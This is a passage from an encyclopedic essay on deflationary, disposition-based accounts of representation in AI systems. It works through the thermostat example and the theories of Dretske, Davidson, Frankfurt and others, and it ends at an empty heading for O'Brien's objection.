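# Deflationary accounts of representation in AI systems based on dispositions to act

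## Representation, content and dispositions

A representation stands for something else, or presents the world as being a certain way. Maps, sentences, dial readings and, on most views, beliefs are representations. Cognitive scientists also look for representations inside animals and machines, and explain what a system does partly by what its inner states represent. A deflationary account explains a notion with fewer or weaker commitments than people usually attach to it. The philosophers Beba Cibralic and James Mattingly have proposed a deflationary account of representation in artificial intelligence. Roughly, they hold that a state of a system represents a condition when the state disposes the system to act in a way suited to that condition, even if the system has no mind.

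They offer it against a familiar argument about machines:

1. Whatever acts has mental representations.
2. Machines have no mental representations.
3. So machines do not act.

A mental representation is a mental state that has content. People usually take beliefs and perceptions to be mental representations. If the argument is sound, "AI agent" is a figure of speech, and a program that books a flight or deletes a database does not act in the sense that a person acts.

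### Why acting seems to require a mind

The premise that ties action to mental representation comes from mainstream philosophy of action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry traces it to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, who made intentional action the basic notion. If someone turns on a light and unknowingly alerts a burglar, alerting the burglar is still something they did, because the same event was intentional under the description "turning on the light". Davidson's work also supplied the standard theory of what makes an event intentional. Mental states that rationalise the movement, such as a desire for light and a belief that the switch will provide it, must cause the movement in the right way.

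That last condition is meant to exclude cases like Davidson's climber, who intends to let go of a rope to be free of the weight of the man hanging from it. The intention unnerves him so badly that his grip loosens. It has caused the movement he intended, but he has not performed an action.

Desires and beliefs have contents, and most people who hold the standard theory take them to be mental representations. Another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this causal theory as possibly the most widely accepted account of intentional action.

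The premise about machines has less support. Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, reported a widespread belief that the symbols in AI programs do not refer to anything, and that this lack of mental representation is fatal to the hope of building an intelligent agent. Davidson thought that only creatures with language have the attitudes that action requires, a test that excluded machines more clearly in 1982 than it does now. According to the *Agency* entry, if mental states must be real inner states with the right contents, it is far from obvious whether artificial systems have them. Theorists still often state the conditions on AI agency in terms of representation, as Shea observes in *Representation and Agency* (2026).

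Some philosophers resist the argument by denying that all agency needs representation. Barandiaran and colleagues, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, count even bacteria as minimal agents, because bacteria regulate their exchanges with their surroundings in ways that sustain them. But their view also requires an agent to maintain itself through a metabolism, which excludes machines. Others would reply that machines do have mental states. This is easy to claim on Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which holds that it is right to ascribe beliefs to a thing whenever doing so predicts its behaviour well.

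The deflationary reply rejects the premise that whatever acts has mental representations. The deflationist agrees that an agent must have representations but denies that they must be mental. Even if machines have no mental representations, then, it doesn't follow that they can't act. But philosophers brought representation into the theory of action because it seemed to explain something, and the deflationist's thinner notion must explain it too. If it can't, the deflationist is no longer talking about the kind of representation that action was thought to require.

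### Vehicle, content and accuracy

A dashboard fuel gauge is enough to introduce the vocabulary. In *Aspects of Cognitive Representation*, Dretske (1984) used it and other simple devices to think about cognition. In a common design, a float sits on the petrol, and its height controls the current that moves a needle.

The position of the needle is the *vehicle*, the physical state that does the representing. Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, points out that a representation has its effects in virtue of its vehicle. Suppose the needle touches a contact at the bottom of the dial and lights a warning lamp. The needle's position closes the circuit, and the fact that this position stands for an empty tank has no further effect on the current.

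The *content* of a representation is what it is about and how it presents that thing. Dretske calls these the topic and the comment. The gauge's topic is the petrol in this particular tank, and its comment, when the needle is at the middle mark, is that the tank is half full. A representation can be about something without presenting it as what it is. A photograph of a black horse, taken from far away and out of focus, may show only a blurry spot. It is still a picture of a black horse, but it does not represent the horse as a horse. Dretske uses "content" only for the comment, but the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that writers generally use it as an umbrella term for anything to do with a state's meaning, and the broad use is more convenient.

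Content fixes an *accuracy condition*, the way the world must be for the representation to be correct. When the needle is at the middle mark, the condition is that the tank is half full. If the float then jams while the tank drains, the needle's position and content stay the same, but the tank no longer meets the condition. The gauge now *misrepresents* the tank, which means that it still represents the tank, but as being a way it is not.

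Many philosophers treat this capacity for error as the defining feature of representation. In *How to think about mental content*, Egan distinguishes states that can misrepresent from natural signs such as smoke and tree rings. Smoke is a sign of fire and rings are a sign of age, but neither can be false. A tree that has survived severe droughts may have fewer rings than years, in which case someone who counts them to find its age will make a mistake, but the rings themselves do not misrepresent it.

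### Content for users and content for the system

Philosophers call the property of being about something *intentionality*. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, illustrate it with the remark that a belief can be about icebergs, while an iceberg is not about anything. The fuel gauge is about something only because a manufacturer printed the marks on the dial and drivers know how to read them. If the scale were printed the other way round, the same needle position would stand for a different level of petrol, even though the float, the current and the needle had not changed. Content that a thing has only because its makers or users give it that content is called *derived* content.

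Müller takes an example from Peter Wallis, the Weather Rock, which is a stone that hangs from a tree in the garden of an Australian club. A sign beside it explains that when the rock is wet it is raining, and when the rock is swinging it is windy. Without the sign and people to read it, the rock would not represent the weather.

*Original* content is content that a state has without anyone assigning it. Beliefs are the usual example. A person's belief that there is water in the jug is about the jug whether or not anyone interprets it. The main reason for thinking that something must have original content is that there would otherwise be a regress. If every representation owed its content to an interpreter, the interpreter's grasp of it would also be a state with content, which would need another interpreter, and so on. Many philosophers stop the regress at mental states and then try to explain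 the content of those states by natural facts, such as the biological function of a state in a frog's brain that helps the frog catch flies. Not everyone accepts that the regress stops in this way, and Dennett has argued that even human minds have only derived content.

The distinction matters because a critic of machine agency can accept that computers are full of representations. A number in a bank's database represents a balance, and a pattern of bits in a chess program represents a position on the board. The critic holds that they represent these things for bank clerks and chess players, but not for the machine. A deflationist therefore can't answer the objection by citing the programmer's labels, and has to show that a state has content for the system it belongs to.

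The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a common answer to what "for the system" could mean if the system has no mind. On this answer, a representation needs both a producer that creates it and a consumer that uses it. Tree rings lack a consumer within the tree, since onlookers can learn the tree's age from them but nothing in the tree reads them. The consumer does not have to be a person and can be another mechanism in the same system. If that is right, whether a state has content for its own system and whether it is mental are separate questions, and the argument against machine agency is appealing partly because it conflates them. One hard case is an ordinary thermometer, which people make to represent temperature. Müller asks whether it is a representation in itself or only for its makers, and the function they gave it does not obviously settle the matter.

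### Dispositions

A glass on a shelf is fragile even if it never breaks. Fragility is a *disposition*, which is a property of doing a certain thing if certain circumstances arise. An object can have a disposition without ever showing it, because those circumstances may never arise.

The natural way to define a disposition is with a conditional. On the simple analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) entry, an object is disposed to do M in circumstances C if and only if it would do M if C were the case. For example, a fragile thing is one that would break if struck. David Lewis states this analysis in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) and says it is false.

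One difficulty is that a glass wrapped carefully in foam seems as fragile as before but would not break if struck, because the foam blocks the process by which a blow breaks it. C. B. Martin argued that the opposite can also happen, and an object can lack a disposition even though it would behave as if it had one. A wire is live when it is disposed to conduct electricity on contact with a conductor. If a dead wire is connected to a device that senses an approaching conductor and makes the wire live just in time, the wire would conduct if a conductor touched it, but Martin holds that it is still dead.

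Lewis repairs the analysis by looking inside the object. Simplified a little, an object is disposed to do M in circumstances C if and only if it has some intrinsic property B such that, if C arose and the object kept B for long enough, C and B would together cause it to do M. The dead wire has no such property, since the outside device would have to supply it. The glass packed in foam is a harder case, because it keeps all its inner structure and still survives the blow. Some philosophers answer that a packed glass is not, strictly, disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without its packing. Two of them, Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen, defend the simple analysis in this way, and they likewise hold that the wire is live while the device is attached. The difficulty is that an exact duplicate of the wire with no device nearby would plainly be dead, so whether a wire is live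 would depend on its surroundings as well as on the wire. Lewis thinks that a thing's dispositions depend only on its intrinsic nature, and the dispute continues.

Philosophers call the property that helps cause a disposition's effect its *causal basis*. For the glass, this is something in the microstructure that, together with a blow, is enough to break it. How the basis relates to the disposition is another open question. David Armstrong took them to be the same property. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson take a disposition to be the property of having some basis or other, which easily explains how a glass and a china cup can both be fragile despite their different inner structures. On that view, two machines built from different parts could share a disposition to act.

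Philosophers of mind discussed dispositions long before anyone applied them to AI. Mumford (1998), in *Dispositions*, gives the example of belief, which brings with it a disposition to behave appropriately when the occasion arises. The deflationary account of representation keeps this link between a state and appropriate behaviour, but doesn't require the state to be a belief or anything else mental. It also relies on the fact that dispositions can be gained and lost. For example, opening or closing a switch can change whether a wire is live, and so what the wire is disposed to do. When a state disposes a system to act, the state is at least part of the causal basis of that disposition, as a glass's microstructure is of its fragility. The vehicle of representation is this state, not the resulting behaviour.

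### What a deflationist can weaken

"Deflationary" covers several positions. A deflationist may weaken the requirements on what kind of state can represent. By contrast, Rupert (2018), in *Representation and mental representation*, reserves the term "mental representation" for states that help to produce intelligent behaviour through distinctively cognitive processing, and takes no stand on whether simpler detectors represent. A deflationist may instead weaken the account of what content is, as Egan does when she treats vehicles as real physical states and their content as a gloss that theorists add to help explain them. Or a deflationist may weaken what people commit themselves to when they ascribe a representation. The instrumentalists Shea describes do this when they hold that to represent a goal is to display a certain pattern of behaviour.

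Cibralic and Mattingly's proposal is mainly of the first sort. The state and the disposition it gives the system are both real, but the state need not belong to a mind.

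## A minimal definition of representation as a disposition to act

Cibralic and Mattingly published their account in *AI & Society*, online in 2022 and in print in 2024. They explain representation by example, as whatever a thermostat is doing with its thermometer. This is fairly simple, since the thermostat is disposed to act as long as the thermometer's reading is outside a given range.

*Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* (Fleig-Goldstein, 2026) reports Mattingly and Cibralic's proposal that simple goal-seeking behaviour, regulated by a minimal internal representation, is enough to make a thermostat an agent that is causally responsible for what it does. Their later textbook, *Machine Agency* (Mattingly and Cibralic, 2025), continues this project. It opens with the question of how agency differs from mindedness, consciousness and intelligence, and later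 devotes a chapter to a minimalist theory of machine agency.

To get from the thermostat example to a definition of representation, we need to identify which features of the thermostat matter, and for that we need to know how a thermostat works.

### How the standard thermostat works

Take a mechanical thermostat that controls a furnace and is set to 20 °C. Inside is a strip of two metals joined face to face. The metals expand by different amounts as they warm, so the strip bends when the temperature changes. Suppose the room is cooling.

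1. The strip cools with the air around it and bends towards an electrical contact.
2. At 19.5 °C it touches the contact. A small magnet pulls it the last part of the way and holds it there.
3. Current flows through the closed circuit and starts the furnace.
4. The furnace warms the room, and the room warms the strip, which begins to bend back.
5. At 20.5 °C the strip pulls free of the magnet, the current stops, the furnace goes off and the room starts to cool again.

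The magnet has two jobs, according to the New World Encyclopedia. It makes the contact firm, and it prevents short bursts of heating, because the room has to warm up noticeably before the strip can break away. Engineers call the resulting gap between the switching points *hysteresis*. GlobalSpec's *Thermostats Information* gives the example of a device that switches 0.5 °C past its set point and does not switch back until the temperature is 0.5 °C below it. The standard thermostat follows the same rule:

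- below 19.5 °C, the heating is on;
- above 20.5 °C, the heating is off;
- anywhere in between, the heating stays as it was.

Because of the last line, the temperature alone does not always determine whether the furnace is running. The documentation for Vensim, a simulation program, gives a similar rule as a formula, with whether the furnace was already on as one of the inputs. Without heating, the house in its example loses 63% of the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature in eight hours, and the furnace adds 10 °F (about 5.6 °C) an hour. With the standard thermostat in that house and an outdoor temperature of 0 °C, the room takes about 24 minutes to cool from 20.5 °C to 19.5 °C and about 20 minutes to warm up again. It therefore passes through 20 °C twice in each cycle, once with the heating off and once with it on.

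The switch was open at the first of those two moments and closed at the second, although the room was at the same temperature. Its position is therefore a poor guide to the temperature. It is more like an instruction, with a closed switch amounting to "keep heating" and an open one to "do not heat". In *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, Ward (2026) calls states that shape what a system does *directive*, in contrast to states that describe how the world is.

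Cibralic and Mattingly's example needs a thermometer as well as a switch. In a mechanical thermostat, the obvious candidate for the thermometer is the strip, though Fey (2003), in *A Thermostat Is Just A Switch*, a column for the heating trade, insists that a thermostat is not a thermometer. Some thermostats also have a separate thermometer on the outside of the case that shows the room's temperature, but it isn't connected to the furnace, so it can't be the one Cibralic and Mattingly have in mind.

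### Building the definition

We can generalise from the example in three steps. This is a reconstruction, and the wording is not Cibralic and Mattingly's own. A state of some part of a system represents a condition when:

1. the state changes what the system is disposed to do;
2. the part goes into and out of that state as a condition outside it changes;
3. what the state disposes the system to do suits that condition, given what the system is for.

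The requirement about dispositions connects representation with action. When the strip touches the contact, the thermostat becomes disposed to run the furnace. Requiring that it actually run the furnace would be simpler but too strict. Suppose the householder cuts the power to the furnace for the summer. On a cold night in June, the strip still bends and closes the contact, but no current flows. The thermostat is in the same state as on a cold night in January and would start the furnace if the power came back. It would be odd if the strip represented the cold in January but not in June just because the power was off.

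To count as a representation, a state must vary with an outside condition as well as change what the system is disposed to do. The thermostat's dial changes what the thermostat is disposed to do. In a room at 21 °C, the thermostat turns the furnace off if the dial is set to 20 °C and on if it is set to 22 °C. But the dial does not represent the room's temperature, because it stays where someone set it however warm or cold the room is.

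The dial may instead represent how warm the householder wants the room to be, which is the one thing outside the thermostat that its position varies with. Cziko, in *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, divides a control system into a sensor, a comparator and an effector. The comparator subtracts the goal from the sensed value and sends the difference to the effector, which acts to reduce it. In a car's cruise control, a reading of 70 miles per hour and a goal of 65 produce an error signal that closes the throttle. Cziko says that the signal the driver puts in represents the goal in the system. The three-step definition gives a similar result for the dial. Turning it to 22 °C disposes the thermostat to heat the room to about 22 °C, which suits a householder who wants that temperature. This seems right, and it means that even a thermostat has two representations, one of the room and one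 of the target. A mechanical thermostat needs no separate part for the comparison, because turning the dial changes the gap between the strip and the contact, and so changes how far the strip has to bend before they meet.

It is also not enough for a state to vary with the temperature if it doesn't change what the system is disposed to do. The thermometer on the outside of the case follows the room's temperature as well as the strip does, but removing it would not change how the furnace behaves. Dretske built a theory of representation around this contrast.

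The requirement that the action suit the condition also excludes a thermostat wired backwards, so that current flows when the strip is warm and stops when it is cold. The strip still varies with the room's temperature and still changes what the thermostat is disposed to do, but the furnace now comes on when the room is already too warm and heats it further. The same wiring would be correct for an air conditioner. As InspectAPedia's *Thermostat Temperature Response* explains, a fall in temperature should turn heating on but turn cooling off, so a thermostat that does both jobs needs a switch to select between them. Nobody could tell whether the device was working properly by examining only the strip and its contact, without knowing what the device was for.

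On the minimal notion, we cannot say that the miswired thermostat represents the warmth correctly and then responds to it badly, at least if the wiring was wrong from the start. A state represents warmth for a system by disposing the system to do what warmth calls for, and no state of the miswired thermostat does that. Some people will prefer the description anyway, and losing it is a real drawback, because we routinely separate representing from responding when we talk about people. Someone can see that a room is hot and still foolishly turn up the heating.

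Cziko stresses that engineers usually build control systems so that a person can set the goal from outside, whereas the goals of living things seem to originate inside them. A thermostat's goal comes from the householder. But unlike the content of a fuel gauge's needle, the strip's content does not depend on an interpreter, and the householder may have no idea that there is a strip inside. Once the goal is to keep the room near 20 °C, it is a physical question which states of which parts achieve it. The strip's content still depends on somebody having wanted a warm room, and a critic of machine agency could reasonably say that this is not independent enough.

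In the standard thermostat, the vehicle is the bend of the strip, and the user is the switching circuit, which turns the furnace on or off according to that bend. The strip represents that the room is below 19.5 °C when it has bent far enough to close the circuit, and that the room is above 20.5 °C when it has bent back far enough to break free. Between those temperatures, the strip does not change the switch. This fits Cibralic and Mattingly's remark about a range, since outside that range, and only there, the thermometer by itself determines what the thermostat is disposed to do.

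### Subtracting the mental

None of this yet gives anyone who studies action a reason to accept the minimal notion. Cibralic and Mattingly's reason is parsimony. They think that existing accounts of mental representation demand too much, and that an account should ascribe only the features that explaining action requires. Their reasoning seems to run as follows:

1. To explain action, a theory must ascribe representations to agents.
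2. It should ascribe to those representations only the features that explaining action requires.
3. Explaining action does not require that the representations be mental.
4. So the representations that action requires need not be mental.

Cibralic and Mattingly allow that the first premise, properly understood, may have some merit. The three philosophers of action they draw on disagree about how much an action involves the mind. Arthur Danto is best known for the idea of a basic action, which is something a person does directly, not by doing something else. Moving a finger is usually a basic action, but switching on a light usually isn't, because people do it by moving a finger. Davidson requires an action to have a mental cause. *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* notes that other causal theorists replace his belief and desire with a single state of intention, but that is also a mental cause.

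Harry Frankfurt is more helpful to the deflationist. He wants to explain the contrast between "what an agent does" and "what merely happens to him" (quoted in Butterfill's lecture notes *Mind and Reality*). When a spider walks, it moves its legs. If a boy ties strings to the legs and pulls them in the same pattern, the legs move but the spider does not move them. Frankfurt thinks the difference is guidance. A movement is guided when some mechanism would correct it if it went off course, even if the mechanism never has to do anything. In another of his examples, a driver coasts downhill, satisfied with the car's speed and direction, and does not touch the controls. The driver is still guiding the car, because he would step in if it began to drift. Guidance in this sense is a disposition, and a thermostat in a room at 20 °C has something like it.

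Frankfurt himself would not have gone so far. When the light fades, a mechanism adjusts a person's pupils, but Frankfurt denies that the person is doing anything. Deflationists who appeal to Frankfurt have to explain why the thermostat is more like the spider than like the pupil. They could answer that the pupil belongs to a larger agent who is not guiding it, whereas the thermostat's mechanism belongs to no larger agent. But this shows at most that nobody else is the agent, and there may be no agent at all. The spider example is also open to doubt, because Butterfill asks whether we can be sure that spiders have no intentions. If they have some, the spider is no longer a case of action without intentions.

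It also matters which sort of action the first premise is about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes goal-directed activity such as the spider's from intentional action, and both from the autonomous acts of self-conscious people. The minimal notion is most plausible for goal-directed activity. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, complains that philosophers who begin with human intentional action find it hard to give a positive account of anything simpler. This is a reason not to apply Davidson's requirements to all agents, but it is not a reason to drop them for intentional action.

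The second premise needs a qualification, because a leaner notion is better only if it explains as much. If we removed the requirement that a representation vary with an outside condition, the notion would be leaner still, but the dial would count as representing the temperature of the room, and we could no longer explain why the furnace comes on when the room gets cold. So we should remove a feature only if no explanation gets worse without it. By this test, we can easily remove mental status in the case of the thermostat. The furnace came on at three in the morning because the room had fallen below 19.5 °C and the strip had bent to the contact. Adding that the strip believed the room was cold doesn't improve the explanation.

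Parsimony also creates a difficulty for the deflationist, because a notion with fewer requirements applies to more things. When someone flushes a toilet, the float in the tank drops and opens a valve, water runs in, and the rising float closes the valve. The float's position varies with the water level, changes what the tank is disposed to do and leads to actions that suit the level, so it is a representation by the three-step definition. A critic might well object that this counts too many things as representations. The critic might add that if we are dropping features that explain nothing, we could drop representation too, since the strip, the magnet and the current already explain why the furnace came on.

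The deflationist's best answer is probably that the mechanical explanation is too specific. Some thermostats tilt a glass bulb so that a drop of mercury closes the circuit, and others use an electronic sensor. In each, some state varies with the room's temperature and disposes the device to heat a cold room, so a description in terms of representation covers them all. If this improves the explanation, parsimony is a reason not to ascribe minds to thermostats, but not a reason to deny that they have representations. If it doesn't, the first premise fails for thermostats, because we can explain what they do without ascribing representations to them.

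The argument depends mostly on its third premise, that the representations need not be mental, and the thermostat example cannot establish it. Someone who denies that thermostats act will reply that explaining what a thermostat does is not explaining an action. The deflationist needs a case that everyone accepts as an action. Suppose a woman feels cold and turns up the heating. We can say, without mentioning anything mental, that she is in an inner state that varies with the cold and disposes her to do something that suits it. This explains her action about as well as the usual mental explanation does. But suppose instead that she is warm, and turns up the heating because her mother is coming in an hour and dislikes cold rooms. No state of hers that varies with the present temperature explains this. We explain it by what she expects and what she wants for her mother. The deflationist can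 reply that these states explain her action because of how they combine, and that non-mental states might combine in the same way. That may be true, but the three-step definition doesn't yet specify how states combine.

Bielecka and Miłkowski, in *Representationalism and Rationality*, reject the third premise for agents who make mistakes. They argue that we need misrepresentation to explain certain failures of action and how agents learn from their mistakes, and they conclude that fallible rational agents must have mental representations. The minimal notion may be able to handle some failures. If someone puts a lamp under the thermostat, the strip stays warm while the rest of the room gets cold, and the furnace stays off because the strip is in a state that suits a warm room. Learning is harder to explain, because nothing in the thermostat changes as a result of the failure, and so it will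 make the same mistake again. A system that learned would need to detect that its action had gone wrong and adjust what it did next. Bielecka and Miłkowski give the deflationist good reason to add these abilities to the account for learners, but it would take a further argument to show that whatever detects the error has to be mental.

Cibralic and Mattingly could also look for support in the debate they cite about scientific models. In *There Is No Special Problem About Scientific Representation*, Callender and Cohen (2006) argue that models don't need their own theory of representation, because most representations get their content from more basic ones. A salt shaker can represent Madagascar if the people at the table agree that it does. Two lanterns in a Boston church could represent to Paul Revere that the British were coming by sea because he and a friend had presumably settled the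 code beforehand. A theory of the basic representations would make cases like these easy to explain. If scientific models need no special notion of representation, it is natural to suspect that machines don't either.

But this support is limited, because the salt shaker represents Madagascar only for the people at the table, and critics of machine agency already accept that machines contain representations of that kind. The deflationist needs a basic representation that is not mental. Callender and Cohen say that philosophers typically take the basic representations to be mental states, and that these need a separate theory, which they do not try to provide. They do leave some room for non-mental ones. In the version of the view that they take from Paul Grice, natural representations such as tree rings have their content independently of anyone's mental states, and the hope is to explain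 other representations in terms of these. Boesch, in *There Is a Special Problem of Scientific Representation*, objects that a model represents partly because scientists establish it as a representation through their shared practice. He may be right about models, but the strip turns on the furnace without anyone having to establish it as a representation. If the strip represents the cold at all, it is a basic representation, and Cibralic and Mattingly cannot rely on Callender and Cohen's account to defend it.

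## Thermometers and thermostats: carrying information and using it

A mercury thermometer and a thermostat both respond to the temperature of a room. The thermometer gives a much finer reading, but only the thermostat turns on the furnace. A representation in the minimal sense must both carry information and have a use. A state *carries information* about a condition when it varies reliably with that condition, so that someone could tell from the state whether the condition holds. Its *use* is the part it plays in producing what the system does next.

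### Two standards for carrying information

In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, Dretske (1983) takes the information in a signal to be the condition at its source on which the signal's properties lawfully depend. A signal carries this information even if nobody receives it. Müller points out that the Weather Rock expands and contracts with the temperature like any other rock, although it would be much harder to read than a thermometer. So every rock carries information about temperature.

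Dretske's standard is strict. A state S carries the information that a condition C holds when C is certain given S and the background conditions k, but not certain given k alone:

P(C | S, k) = 1 and P(C | k) < 1

Encyclopedia.pub gives the example of a red light that signals a goal. If the light sometimes came on without a goal, it would not carry the information that someone had scored. So a state can't carry false information in this sense, as Ludwig (1993) notes in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*. Since a representation can be wrong, representing something takes more than carrying information about it.

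Suppose the standard thermostat is working and only the air in the room warms the strip. If the switch is open, the room is certainly not below 19.5 °C, because otherwise the switch would have closed. If the switch is closed, the room is certainly not above 20.5 °C. But a closed switch doesn't carry the information that the room is below 19.5 °C, since it stays closed while the room warms up. Only the switch's closing carries the information that the room has just cooled to 19.5 °C.

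A weaker standard requires only that the state make the condition more probable. Suppose that a room is cold on 10 of 100 occasions, and that a sensor shows "cold" on 9 of those 10 and on 9 of the other 90. When it shows "cold", the probability that the room is cold rises from 10% to 50%. By the weaker standard, this reading carries the information that the room is cold, but by the strict standard it doesn't. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, use a standard between these two, which requires a strong correlation.

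The minimal notion probably needs a less strict standard, like theirs. The state of a real thermostat's strip doesn't make the room's temperature certain, because a lamp or a draught can always heat or cool the strip. A defender of the strict standard can count the absence of such interference as a background condition, but then the strip carries information only when that condition holds, and a householder can't tell from the strip whether it does.

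The drawback of a looser standard is that a state then carries information about many things. In Lockery and Stich's example, a tree's unusually wide fifth ring indicates that the tree grew vigorously in its fifth year, and if the tree stood in a dry place, the ring may also indicate that the year was wet. Similarly, a warm strip makes it more likely that the sun is shining, or that there are people in the house. Information alone doesn't settle which condition the strip represents. The way the thermostat uses the strip helps settle it, because turning off the furnace is a suitable response to a warm room and has little to do with whether anyone is home.

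### How much information each device carries

Claude Shannon's theory of communication gives a way to measure information. Adams explains in *Informational turn in philosophy* why it appealed to Dretske. Shannon studied how to reproduce at one place a message selected at another, and Dretske could treat the world as the source of the message and a would-be knower as the receiver.

The unit of information is the *bit*, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A device with N distinguishable states can carry at most log₂ N bits at a time. A thermometer readable to 0.1 °C from 0 to 50 °C has about 500 readings, so it carries at most about 9 bits (log₂ 500 ≈ 9). The thermostat's switch has two positions, so it carries at most 1 bit.

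These are upper limits, which a device reaches only if all its states are equally likely. In a room that stays between 19.5 °C and 20.5 °C, the thermometer shows only eleven different readings, which is at most about 3.5 bits. How much a state S carries about the temperature T is their *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing S reduces one's uncertainty about T:

I(T; S) = H(T) − H(T | S)

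Here H is uncertainty in bits. By this measure the switch can carry far less than 1 bit. In the Vensim house, with the outdoor temperature at 0 °C, the room is below 20 °C about half the time when the heating is on and about half the time when it is off. Knowing the position of the switch would therefore not help someone work out which side of 20 °C the room was on. They could work out whether the room was getting warmer or cooler, but that is because the switch controls the furnace.

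Dretske calls the statement "The cup has coffee in it" digital, because it says nothing more specific about the cup or the coffee. He calls a photograph of the cup analog, because it shows that there is coffee in the cup by showing roughly how much. The thermometer is also analog, because it shows that a room is below 19.5 °C by showing how warm the room is. A furnace that is either on or off doesn't need the extra detail.

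Dennett, Dretske and colleagues (1994), in *The explanatory role of information*, treat the mind as a control system driven by information, and suggest that mutual information can give meaning a role in explaining what such a system does. A controller needs some information about what it controls, but the amount of information a state carries doesn't determine whether that state controls anything. The wall thermometer carries up to nine times as much information as the switch but doesn't control anything by itself.

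### Whose disposition is it?

On the minimal notion, then, the strip represents the cold for the thermostat because it disposes the thermostat to start the furnace, while the height of the mercury doesn't represent the cold for the thermometer, which isn't disposed to do anything further with it. Some variants are less clear.

| Case | Disposition to act | Whose it is |
|---|---|---|
| A wall thermometer that nobody reads | None | Nobody's |
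| A wall thermometer, and a person who reads it and lights a fire | To light a fire when it is cold | The person's |
| The same thermometer inside a thermostat | To start the furnace when it is cold | The thermostat's |
| A thermostat after someone has cut its output wire | To close the contact when it is cold | The thermostat's, but the heating system is no longer disposed to heat the room |
| A program that works out the right heater setting and only displays it | To display the setting | The program's, but only a reader is disposed to change the heater |

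Some philosophers would say that an unread thermometer represents the temperature. In *Naturalizing Phenomenology?*, McIntyre reports Dretske's later view that a system represents a property if and only if it has the function of indicating it. A thermometer has that function because its makers gave it one, whether or not anyone reads it. A deflationist can accept this and say that the thermometer represents the temperature for people but not for itself.

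O'Brien's account in *How Does Mind Matter?* fits the first two cases well. He treats representation as a relation between a vehicle, an object and an *interpretation*, which is an effect the vehicle has on its user. A public representation such as a map has its effect by making someone think about the object, and a map that nobody reads has only the capacity to do so. O'Brien avoids a regress of interpreters by taking the interpretation of a mental vehicle to be a change in how the subject is disposed to behave towards the object. This is very close to the minimal notion, except that O'Brien is describing minds. On his account, the thermometer on the wall represents the cold through the person who reads it, and it is her own inner state that disposes her to light the fire.

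The same thermometer can be used without anyone reading it. Mercury conducts electricity, so someone could run two wires into the tube so that the mercury completes a circuit when it rises far enough, triggering a relay that turns off a furnace. The mercury would carry the same information as before, but it would now also dispose the device to act. Whether a state has a use therefore depends on its surroundings as well as on the state itself.

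The case of the cut wire is harder because the wire was part of the heating system. The strip still closes the contact in a cold room, just as it would when the furnace has no power in summer, and the thermostat keeps its disposition. But without the wire, the system as a whole is not disposed to heat a cold room. So the strip still represents the cold for the thermostat, but no longer for the heating system. By the same reasoning, a new thermostat boxed in an unheated warehouse represents the cold. This sounds odd, though perhaps no odder than calling a glass fragile while it is still in its box.

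The program might go through the same steps as an electronic thermostat and differ only in its output. Its inner states vary with the temperature and dispose it to display "heating on" in a cold room. If its purpose is to give advice, that output is suitable, and the program satisfies the three-step definition. A deflationist could avoid this result by denying that displaying something is acting, but a lookout who shouts a warning has acted, even though other people steer the ship. It seems better to accept that the program has a minimal representation and to specify that it is disposed to advise, not to heat. A digital thermometer, whose sensor drives a separate display, then has one too, although a mercury thermometer doesn't. This is awkward for anyone who introduced the minimal notion to separate thermometers from thermostats.

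### Dretske on what the strip is for

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske used the thermostat to explain how a state that merely indicates something, which is his term for carrying information about it, comes to represent it. His account has three stages:

1. A state C indicates a condition F, as the bend of the strip indicates the temperature.
2. Because C indicates F, something makes C a cause of a movement M. An engineer builds the strip into the furnace's switch because of what its bend indicates.
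3. C thereby acquires the function of indicating F, and from then on it represents F, even on an occasion when it fails to indicate it.

Dretske wanted to show how the meaning of an inner state could help to explain behaviour when physical causes already seem to explain all of it. He distinguished two kinds of cause, which Ludwig illustrates with the thermostat in his house. It turns on the heater when the temperature falls below 68 °F (20 °C). The fall in temperature is the *triggering cause*, which sets the process off. The *structuring cause* is whatever arranged the thermostat so that a fall in temperature starts the heater rather than some other appliance, in this case somebody's earlier work on the wiring.

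Lockery and Stich imagine a friend's house where the garage door opens by itself as the day gets warmer. The triggering cause is the heat, which bends a strip in a thermostat and closes a circuit to the door's motor. A visitor who learned this would still want to know the structuring cause, or why someone connected a thermostat to a garage door. Perhaps they wanted to cool the house, let the dog out, or play a joke. In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, Dretske applies the distinction to a computer, where moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

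On this view, what a state means is one of the structuring causes. The strip controls the furnace because of what it indicates. Lockery and Stich remark that the thermostat isn't a very interesting case, because the engineer who did the structuring had beliefs and goals that remain unexplained. Dretske's more important case is a rat that gets food if it presses a lever while a light is on. At first, the brain state that indicates the light has no effect on the rat's paw. After enough rewards, that state causes the rat to press the lever, and the state has this effect because it indicates the light. Nobody needed to understand the rat's brain or decide what the state was for. Dretske counts the result as a simple belief. Lockery and Stich think it is a poor model of human belief but a useful kind of representation for animal psychology, and a deflationist could welcome that verdict.

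Ludwig's main objection is that the strip acquires the function of indicating the temperature only when it already controls the switch, so its having that function can't explain why it came to control the switch. What explains this is that the strip indicated the temperature beforehand. Dretske replied, to an earlier version of Ludwig's paper, that representational properties still point to the causally relevant properties. Ludwig finds it mysterious why we should then mention representation at all, when we could cite the earlier information directly. Dretske also can't say that a state represents whatever it once indicated, because then almost everything that has lasted for any time would represent something.

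*Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003) reports another widespread complaint, that Dretske explains why one type of state causes one type of movement, when critics wanted to know what meaning contributes on each particular occasion. The minimal notion avoids both objections because it doesn't use representation to explain how the wiring came about. It explains why the furnace came on last night by the strip's state and what that state disposed the thermostat to do. But a deflationist then can't use Dretske's account of what representation adds to a physical explanation, and needs another one.

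### O'Brien's objection

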